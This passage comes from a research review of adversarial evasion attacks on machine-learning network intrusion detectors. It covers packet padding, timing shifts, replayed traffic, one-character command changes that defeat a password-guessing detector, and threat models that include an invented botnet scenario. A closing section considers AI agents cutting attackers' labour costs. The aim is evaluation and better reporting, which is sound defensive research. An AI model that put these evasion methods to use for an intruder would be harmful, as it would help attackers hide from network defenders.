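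Drift can make padding look more effective than it is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of a botnet's flows when it is new, and 78% of the padded flows four years later. If it would have caught only 80% of the unpadded flows by then, drift accounts for 19 percentage points of the drop and padding for two. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi therefore compared padded and unpadded flows under the same drift. They found that padding lowered the detection rate overall but harmed the attacker in some cases.

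elShehaby and Matrawy make much of this second finding, pointing out that padding can make malicious flows easier to detect and that the attacker has no way of knowing. The effect of padding also varied by model in their own tests. Suppose that padding cuts detection from 90% to 60% on half of all detectors and raises it to 95% on the rest. An attacker with many targets gains on average, while one with a single target has an even chance of making things worse. This limits what an attacker can expect from padding, but it doesn't make the successful cases unrealistic. The bytes travel in real packets, and a botnet operator can have the controller ignore them. The question of how the attacker found the change barely arises, because there was nothing to find.

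*Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, a newer paper by Ennaji and colleagues, assumes an attacker who has compromised a device on an industrial network and controls only when that device sends its packets. The detector computes statistics over fixed windows of time, so moving a packet into a neighboring window changes the statistics for both windows. The attacker needs no queries, surrogate model or sample of benign traffic, but must guess how long the windows are and when they start. On two industrial datasets, the attack reduced detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and left detection of other kinds of traffic almost unchanged.

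### Whether the altered attacks still worked

Han and colleagues replayed their altered traffic against virtual machines set up to resemble the original targets, to test whether it still worked. The table shows four of the six attacks.

| Attack | Result measured | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by botnet malware | Open devices found | 8 in 0.8 s | 8 in 2.4 s |
| Port scan | Open ports found | 3 in 6.6 s | 3 in 26.9 s |
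| Password guessing | Guesses sent | 60 in 2.8 s | 60 in 11.3 s |
| Distributed flood | Bandwidth | 107 Mbit/s | 68 Mbit/s |

Han and colleagues conclude that the attack's effect stayed the same in every case, but they measured the final effect only for the two scans. They didn't know the server's real password in the password-guessing attack, so they reasoned that the same guesses must give the same result. That is sensible unless the delays cause a timeout. The fourfold slowdown would increase the time needed to try the earlier list of 10,000 guesses from 83 minutes to about five and a half hours, which many attackers could accept.

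Evasion cut the flood's bandwidth by more than a third, from 107 to 68 megabits per second, and nobody measured whether a service stopped answering. Evasion could still help an attacker. Kitsune originally caught 97% of the flood's packets, so a network that blocked everything Kitsune flagged would have let through about 3 megabits per second. With evasion, it would let through roughly 39, assuming packets of equal size. That could overwhelm a small office's connection but would have little effect on a large data centre.

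These tests are limited, but more direct than much of the other evidence. elShehaby and Matrawy credit three attacks with preserving their malicious function: *Adv-Bot*, the padding attack, and the earlier attack by Ennaji and colleagues that relied on side signals. But they also write that existing attacks on traffic lack any evaluation of whether the altered examples remain malicious. These statements are consistent only if the credit is for how the attacks were designed, not for tests on a victim. The criticism also rests on the 2023 survey by He and colleagues, which is older than two of the three attacks. Because elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed only work from 2022 onwards, their list of practical attacks omits the one by Han and colleagues, who did at least replay their traffic.

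Replaying a recording is still easier than attacking live. Han and colleagues describe their attack as offline because it alters existing traffic. During a real attack, the program would have to set its delays before the server's reply times were known.

### Running the attack differently on a live network

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, extend this objection to most research on traffic-level evasion. They reviewed 316 papers and found that experimenters had altered data after collecting it, whether as packets, flows or feature vectors. An attacker would often struggle to change one particular packet by an exact amount, especially if the content is encrypted. The packets that reach the sensor may also differ from those that left the attacker's machine. (The live tests by Homoliak and colleagues, described earlier, seem to be at least a partial exception.)

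Verkerken and colleagues instead study what an attacker can do by giving different commands to machines it already controls. They define a host-space perturbation as any other operations O′ that reach the same goal G from the same machines H as the attacker's original operations O. The definition doesn't require the new operations to evade detection.

Their main experiment concerns password guessing against SSH, a protocol for remote access. A detector caught every flow produced by one command, but caught none after the researchers changed a single character in the command. They found this both on benchmark datasets and on a real network.

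This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary attacker can produce evasive traffic. A real program generated the packets, so their features are consistent and a sender could have caused them. The attacker also doesn't need the detector's gradients, a surrogate model or the detector's verdicts. But an outsider would have no way to know which changes will help, because they wouldn't know what data the detector had learned from, as the researchers did.

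The result may not reveal a weakness to adversarial attacks in the usual sense. A detector that misses every flow after such a small change to the command has probably learned the traffic of one program with one setting, not password guessing in general. Engelen and colleagues' random forest had a similar problem, because it learned how particular attack programs closed their connections. Training on several settings might remove much of the weakness, and an experimenter could check this by testing on a setting left out of the training data. If detection recovered, the original failure would mainly reflect narrow training data. An organisation that had already deployed the detector would be equally exposed whatever the cause.

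Researchers can also disagree about what counts as the same goal under this definition. Verkerken and colleagues note that a goal can be defined broadly, such as scanning for open ports, or narrowly, such as scanning for them slowly with a particular program. If the goal is broad, a scan that takes a month is as good as one that takes a minute. A study that uses this definition should therefore report how long the new attack takes, as well as whether it reaches its goal.

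### What realistic limits cost the attacker

Few experiments compare limited and unlimited attacks on the same detector and data, so it is hard to tell how much success an attacker loses by obeying these limits. Han and colleagues left out feature-space attacks because those produce no traffic to test, but compared their method with an earlier traffic-level attack by Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The earlier attack did worse in all 24 comparisons, even though its attacker knew more. For botnet traffic, it scored 95.0% against 99.4% for Han's method on Kitsune, and 0.5% against 33.6% on an isolation forest with the same features.

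Knowing the detector's internals can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because a fully informed attacker could ignore that knowledge and run Han and colleagues' search. The comparison shows that their search was better, but it is weak evidence of how much seeing inside the detector helps. Measuring that would require running the same search twice, once with the surrogate and once with the real model.

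Comparisons within a single method are more informative. When Han and colleagues reduced the attacker's allowance to one extra packet for every five and twice the original time, the evasion rate usually fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Without any knowledge of the features, it fell by 16 to 62 points, depending on the attack. In a comparison by Ennaji and colleagues, an attack that queries the detector succeeded more often than their timing attack but needed many queries for each window. Zaro's attacks were only slightly less successful when they had to respect the feature identities. Keeping features consistent may therefore hinder an attacker less than a lack of time, knowledge or feedback, though these results come from different detectors.

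Comparing figures from separate papers doesn't show how much realistic limits reduce an attack's success. Kumar and colleagues report a success rate up to 29.93% higher than FGSM, PGD and a related method, but all of these attacks edit flow features. In elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining experiment, PGD reduced a support vector machine's detection of attacks to zero, while Han and colleagues got 84.6% of botnet traffic past another support vector machine. The difference of about 15 points can't be attributed to realistic limits, because the two experiments used different data, features and training.

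### Why botnets are the strongest case

Much of the evidence for evasion that can be carried out on real networks concerns botnets. It includes *Adv-Bot*, the padding study, and the attack by Wu, Fang and colleagues, which relied on the detector's verdicts. Botnet operators often control both ends of the connection and lose little if a command arrives late.

However, in Han and colleagues' tests with packet features, the flood evaded four of the six classifiers more easily than the botnet traffic did, so the evasion rates alone don't show that botnets are especially good at evading detection. The botnet traffic came from malware scanning other devices, so the operator controlled only one side of the exchange and the victims sent the replies. A test on messages between the malware and its controller would have given the attacker more freedom.

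Botnet attacks stand out because altering them weakens or slows them. The altered flood lost 36% of its bandwidth, which may determine whether the victim's service stays up. The altered scan took three times as long but still found all eight devices.

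## Threat models proposed for intrusion research and what results under them show

Evasion rates depend heavily on what the experimenter assumes the attacker knows and can do. In Han and colleagues' port-scan test, for example, knowing the detector's features nearly tripled the share of packets the attacker hid. A threat model states these assumptions. Researchers have proposed several ways to standardise these assumptions for intrusion detection.

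### Five powers, ranked by feasibility

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker by five "powers", each with several levels. The table shows which level they consider easiest to obtain and which they consider hardest.

| Power | What it covers | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading or adding to the data behind the model | No access | Access to a vendor's data |
| Feature set | Knowing which features the model receives | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
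| Detection model | Knowing the trained model | No knowledge | Full knowledge of a vendor's model |
| Oracle | Seeing verdicts on chosen inputs | No feedback | Unlimited feedback, unless the product is for sale |
| Manipulation depth | Where the attacker makes the change | Traffic | Feature vector |

The most realistic attacker in Apruzzese and colleagues' ranking has only the most easily obtained level of each power. This attacker changes real traffic, guesses some of the features, and has no access to the detector's verdicts or training data. They think someone of average skill could mount such an attack cheaply. Attacks that need verdicts come next, and are feasible mainly when the target uses a product that the attacker can buy. They call attacks unrealistic if they need the full feature list, or the model or training data of a detector that an organisation runs itself. Attacks that require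 breaking into a vendor and attacks that work only on feature vectors rank last.

The ranking comes from reasoning about how organisations deploy detectors, not from data on how often attackers obtain each power. It still helps in judging results, because a large effect may depend on an implausible attacker. In a poisoning attack by Li and colleagues, for example, accuracy fell from over 95% to nearly 50%, but the attacker knew all the features and could read the whole training set and add samples to it. The altered flood by Aiken and Scott-Hayward had a smaller effect, with an attacker who knew only some of the features. Apruzzese and colleagues rate the flood as realistic and the poisoning attack as unrealistic.

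They also classified attacks published up to March 2021. Only five of the 38 entries in their table, about 13%, changed traffic, while the other 33 edited features. Some papers have two entries, and some entries cover two papers. Four entries concern poisoning rather than evasion, and excluding them raises the share that changed traffic to about 15%.

Two of the five traffic-level attacks used datasets of Tor and VPN traffic, not intrusions. Only the altered flood was at the easiest level for all five attacker powers. The table lists Han and colleagues' attack as needing hundreds of queries, but that entry refers to a 2020 preprint. In the later version, the attacker did not see the detector's verdicts, so the attack would also qualify when the attacker knows some of the features.

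These counts are more than five years old. elShehaby and Matrawy wrote in 2026 that most attacks in the field still edit features, but they cite the 2021 survey for this claim. The review of 316 papers by Verkerken and colleagues is newer, but it groups attacks that edit packets with attacks that edit feature tables, so it cannot be used to update the 13% figure.

The five powers don't separately specify which side of the conversation the attacker controls. Suppose one attacker guesses passwords on a company's server from outside, while another runs both an infected machine and its controller. Both may change real traffic, guess some features and see no verdicts, so their five powers are identical. But only the botnet operator can change the backward packets directly.

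Apruzzese and colleagues also assume that the attacker has already infected at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden. This assumption is reasonable for botnets and data theft but less suitable for an outsider's flood or scan, which may be the attacker's first contact with the network.

### An attack tree and a survey of realistic examples

elShehaby and Matrawy organise many of the same assumptions as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. At the top of their tree, the attacker can alter either feature vectors or packets. To alter a feature vector usefully, the attacker needs access to it, knowledge of which features can change, and up-to-date knowledge of the model. An outsider normally fails at the first of these requirements.

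Packets are easier to reach, but the attacker must keep the communication valid and the attack harmful. In elShehaby and Matrawy's tree, the attacker must also handle side effects on other features and work out which packet changes will produce the desired features. They put a question mark beside each step they consider doubtful. They consider three routes somewhat feasible: blind changes, side signals, and a surrogate trained on current data. Each has serious drawbacks, as earlier sections described.

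An attack tree shows how one missing requirement can stop an attack. If an attack needs four independent steps and each succeeds half the time, only one attempt in 16 works. But elShehaby and Matrawy don't estimate the probability of each step or the effort it takes, so a step that would take a week gets the same question mark as one that would take years.

The tree also makes some attacks on packets look harder than they are. elShehaby and Matrawy write that attackers who change packets must deal with all the constraints on features. This is true for an attacker who wants packets that match a calculated vector, but an attacker who runs a program with a different setting doesn't have to calculate anything, because real packets always produce features that are consistent with one another. The one-character change that Verkerken and colleagues made to a password-guessing command does not fit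 well in either branch of the tree.

elShehaby and Matrawy also treat backward features as out of reach. They therefore deal with direction more explicitly than the five powers do, but give a botnet operator who runs both endpoints the same answer as an outsider.

According to elShehaby and Matrawy, *SoK*, by Vitorino and colleagues, surveys techniques that can generate realistic adversarial examples. It therefore focuses more on the altered traffic than on the attacker. This helps rule out malformed or contradictory records, but a flow can be realistic in this sense and still contain replies that the attacker could not cause. elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that the survey does not consider models that change over time.

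| Assumption | Five powers | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and feedback | Separate levels for data, features, model and verdicts | Insider knowledge, guesses, queries or side signals |
| Position | Already inside the network | Mostly outside |
| Direction of control | No separate term | Backward features out of reach |
| Continued harm | A separate check | A required step when changing packets |
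| Effort | Part of the ranking | No scale |
| Changes to the model | Mainly a possible route to poisoning | A reason the attacker needs current knowledge |

### A complete threat model

The invented example below covers the five powers and the details they leave out. In it, an attacker has infected an office computer and wants it to collect commands once an hour for 30 days.

| Element | Assumption |
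|---|---|
| Goal | Receive at least 95% of commands within an hour, without staff investigating |
| Position | One infected computer inside the network |
| Direction of control | The attacker runs both the infected computer and its controller, but not the path between them |
| Training data | No access, although the infected computer can record its own traffic |
| Feature set | A guess that duration, byte totals and packet counts matter |
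| Detection model | No knowledge |
| Oracle | No feedback, because the network doesn't block traffic automatically |
| Manipulation depth | Changes to the program that sends the packets |
| Limits | Up to five minutes of delay and 100 extra bytes per packet |
| Preparation | One version of the program, fixed before the first contact |

The outside password guesser would have a different goal, position, direction of control and limits, but the rows for the five powers could stay almost the same.

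The evasion rate an attacker needs depends on whether the goal is to raise no alerts or only to avoid an investigation. The infected computer makes 720 contacts over 30 days. If the altered traffic evades the detector 99% of the time and alerts are independent, the chance that no contact raises an alert is 0.99⁷²⁰, or about 0.07%. But if staff investigate only 2% of alerts, the attacker has about an 87% chance of avoiding an investigation.

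A detailed threat model is useful only if the experiment follows it. In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek use the five powers to describe an insider with administrative access to an electricity network. The detector analyses network flows. The insider knows the detector's features but not its algorithm, and trains surrogate models on recorded traffic.

Mutua and colleagues applied FGSM and JSMA to a table of data with 128 features and tested three classifiers. Of these features, 116 are electrical measurements, such as voltage, current and frequency, from four measuring units. The other 12 come from control-room logs.

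| Classifier | Accuracy without attack (%) | FGSM, ε = 0.45 (%) | JSMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.64 | 72.03 | 70.90 |
| Random forest | 84.73 | 68.02 | 64.16 |
| Naive Bayes | 57.42 | 32.05 | 29.34 |

Mutua and colleagues say that their approach works on traffic and respects its constraints, but they got these results by editing a table of measurements. This insider might still be able to make some of those edits, since someone who controls the measuring devices could report false values, which would change the features more directly than altering packets could. But the voltages and currents in an electrical circuit are linked, so editing them independently could produce contradictory readings. The attacker also trained on half of the same dataset, which may be more data than an insider could collect. The results therefore show how sensitive the classifiers are to false measurements,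 but don't test the flow-based attack in the threat model.

### Why a white-box result is not an upper bound on risk

Researchers often justify testing against unrealistically powerful attackers by arguing that a detector that survives them will also survive weaker ones. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that white-box attacks give "an upper bound on vulnerability". elShehaby and Matrawy reason similarly when they test retraining and simple neural networks against attackers with full access.

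If two attackers can make the same changes, the one who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge, so its best possible attack is at least as good. But an attacker who knows the model can't necessarily make every change that an ordinary attacker could. FGSM and PGD restrict each feature to a small range around its original value, while someone sending real packets can wait a minute or double the amount of data.

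A white-box test gives an upper bound on risk only if the permitted changes include everything a real attacker could do and the search finds any evasive vector among them. A small box around each flow usually fails the first requirement. It also contains vectors that no traffic could produce, so the test can underestimate or overestimate the risk.

Two invented detectors illustrate this with the seven-packet flow from earlier. One raises an alert if the longest packet is at least 480 bytes, and the other if the byte rate is at least 500 bytes per second. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the standard deviations are 400 bytes for the longest packet and 800 bytes per second for the byte rate.

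| Alert rule | Original value | Lowest value in the box | Result of the test | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest packet at least 480 bytes | 500 | 460 | Evasion | Nothing, because the server sends the 500-byte packet |
| Byte rate at least 500 | 600 | 520 | No evasion | Stretch the flow to 2.67 seconds, for a rate of 450 |

If the server's replies stay the same, the test would show the detector that this client can't evade failing completely and the byte-rate detector, which it can evade, succeeding completely. A larger box would reveal the byte-rate detector's weakness, but it would also contain more impossible vectors. If the box were large enough to include every possible change, then for almost any detector it would probably contain some vector that the detector classifies as benign. The upper bound would then be valid but too close to 100% to be useful.

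The argument for keeping adversarial changes small comes from image research, where a viewer might notice a large change. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers do not have to keep their changes imperceptible. This is especially true on networks, where nobody looks at most flows. An attacker must still avoid other alarms and keep the attack working, but a long delay may meet both conditions more easily than a tiny change to a TCP flag.

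The search can also miss vectors inside the box that would evade the detector. FGSM takes only one step, and PGD follows the gradient from its starting point, so either can fail where another method would succeed. The flat gradients that elShehaby and Matrawy found in ReLU networks are one possible cause of such failures.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their changes may not correspond to possible traffic, but argue that a budget of at most 0.1 represents modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make. Although each adjustment may be modest, the attacker would have to make all of them together, and some of the 30 features, including byte rate, packet rate, duration and packet counts, cannot change independently. The features also include a flow identifier converted to a number, and adding a small fraction to it has no meaning.

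### What feature-space tests can establish

A feature-space test measures how sensitive a model is to a particular set of changes, and is useful if the experimenter claims no more than that. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Tabular foundation models learn from many other tables beforehand, then classify new rows using labelled examples supplied at the time. The researchers describe their results as "model-space vulnerability" and say that the altered records might not be possible traffic.

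Nassiri and colleagues compared each calculated change with random noise within the same limits and reported the gap between the two success rates. On CIC-IDS2017, the gap for TabICL was 35.1 percentage points at ε = 0.05, meaning that the calculated changes fooled the model on about 35 more rows in every 100 than noise did. At the larger budget of ε = 0.5, the gap was only 0.6 points, so noise fooled the model almost as often. The high success rate at that budget shows that TabICL is fragile in general, not that the attack found an especially harmful direction.

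Other models reacted differently. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from household devices, the calculated attack changed XGBoost's correct predictions on 64.7% of rows at ε = 0.5, while noise changed them on 26.1%. The direction of the change to the data therefore mattered in this case. Both rates count any correct prediction that changed, so they may include harmless flows that became false alarms.

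This comparison takes little effort to run and would have helped interpret several earlier results, including elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining experiment. However, random noise in a feature table differs from a blind change to traffic because noise also breaks the links between features.

Researchers can also compare models under one budget if the budget means the same thing for each. Raj and colleagues tested a random forest and two neural networks on 12 classes of traffic. At ε = 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%, while the network they call a CNN kept 95.48%. That network consists of fully connected layers, so it is not convolutional in the usual sense. They recommend this kind of network to organisations that expect attackers to manipulate their traffic.

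In Zaro's experiments, by contrast, a random forest still caught 99.8% of altered attack flows at budgets of up to 0.2, while both neural networks did worse. The two studies used different data and scales for ε, and Zaro let the attacker change only about half of the features. Raj and colleagues also counted it as an error when a model mistook one attack for another, even though this would still raise an alert. The ranking therefore seems to depend on which changes the experimenter allows and which errors they count, and neither ranking is enough on its own to choose a detector.

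Even within one experiment, equal values of ε may not represent equally capable attackers. In elShehaby and Matrawy's study of simple networks, attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of inputs rose from 30 to 123. They conclude that extra features give attackers more to exploit. That is true of FGSM, which can shift every input by ε, but computing more statistics from the same packets gives the sender no new way to change those packets. If the inputs included the byte total in both bytes and kilobytes, FGSM could raise one and lower the other, which no real traffic could do. Part of the apparent benefit of fewer features may therefore come from testing with FGSM.

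### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Robustness to gradient attacks would matter less if nobody used them outside research. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, claim that nobody does in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the group could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. The paper covers machine learning in security generally, not intrusion detection specifically.

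*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others have described as real-world attacks, mostly from the public collection MITRE ATLAS. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a real product without malicious intent, and it is unclear who else would want to do so. Liang and colleagues' attack on Chrome's phishing classifier seems to belong to the second group. It exposed a weakness in a widely used product but did not show that criminals had exploited it.

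Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a 2020 industry study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, which found that companies knew about adversarial attacks but did not make them a top priority because no defence was truly effective in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues take this as evidence that most published attacks are infeasible. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a company may also neglect a real danger that it has no good way to reduce.

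A stronger objection is that successful evasion may leave no record, because an organisation may never discover an attack if its detector raises no alert. Even if it discovers the attack, the traffic may not show how the attacker chose that traffic. A recorded delay of 1.7 seconds, for example, could have come from a gradient calculation, a lucky guess or a slow computer. Investigators would probably need the attacker's tools or messages to tell these apart.

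The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that such attacks are rare if investigators could easily recognise one. Suppose attackers used gradients in 1% of break-ins and investigators examined 1,000 break-ins. If investigators could recognise 5% of the gradient attacks, they would have about a 61% chance of finding none. If they could recognise 90%, that chance would be about 0.01%. The 1,000 break-ins would also exclude any attacks that nobody discovered.

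This objection explains why evidence of such attacks might be missing, but it is not evidence that they happen. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and some of these are easier. An intruder with a stolen password, for instance, may be able to log in without sending any traffic that looks like an attack. On balance, the absence of known cases is moderate evidence that gradient attacks are rare, and weaker evidence that they never occur.

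The difficulty of carrying out gradient-based attacks on real networks is not evidence that evasion is rare, because an attacker can evade a detector without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of using a gradient to choose them. On a network, the lack of verdicts would still make it hard for this attacker to tell which change was best. Blind padding and different program settings don't require that feedback. These simple methods deserve at least as much attention in tests as FGSM and PGD, because attackers need so little information to use them.

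### Attacker effort when AI agents do the work

Several objections to published attacks rely on how much skilled work the attacks require. For example, Apruzzese and colleagues think that only skilled and highly motivated attackers would buy the target's detector, copy its network and experiment in private. That judgement dates from 2021, when people would have had to do most of this work. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, could greatly reduce the human effort it takes.

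An agent that is good at breaking into systems may not be good at evading a trained network detector. It might have no better idea than a person of which traffic a hidden model will classify as benign.

Cheaper labour would weaken some objections much more than others. Suppose a private copy of the target's detector costs $20,000 and the experts who set it up and test it cost $80,000. If agents cut the labour cost by 90%, the total falls from $100,000 to $28,000, most of which is the price of the product. Many more attackers could then afford private testing. Agents could also make it cheaper to train surrogates, guess likely features from documentation, or write programs that alter traffic.

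Agents would make less difference to the problem of feedback. A program that sends 100 queries is as likely to raise alerts as a person who sends the same queries, and neither can see the administrators' console. An agent might choose its queries better, but it cannot learn from them if the detector's verdict has no observable effect. An agent also cannot make a server send longer replies than it can, or produce a flow that breaks a feature identity.

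Defenders could use agents too. Staff in the earlier examples investigated only 2% of alerts, so a botnet operator's search could easily go unnoticed. If agents made it practical to investigate every alert, they would examine the first one the search triggered. This would help only if the agents could distinguish real attacks from the many false alarms.

Anyone who calls an attack impractical should say whether the obstacle is labour, money, access or an impossible combination of features. An attack judged impractical mainly because of the labour involved may need to be reassessed if agents greatly reduce that labour.

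### What a paper should report

Most of the misunderstandings in this area would be easier to avoid if every paper on evasion reported the following:

- the attacker's goal and position, and which endpoints the attacker runs;
- the level of each of the five powers, and how the attacker could plausibly obtain it;
- whether the experiment edited features or changed packets, and which extractor version and timeouts it used;
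- the limits on the attacker's changes, including any large changes that the test excluded;
- the number of queries, including those made while training the attack, and how many raised alerts;
- the detection rate for the original traffic, for the altered traffic, and for random changes within the same limits;
- the share of all original attacks that both evaded detection and still worked, counting invalid and failed attempts as failures;
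- the time, number of machines and money that the altered attack needed, compared with the original.
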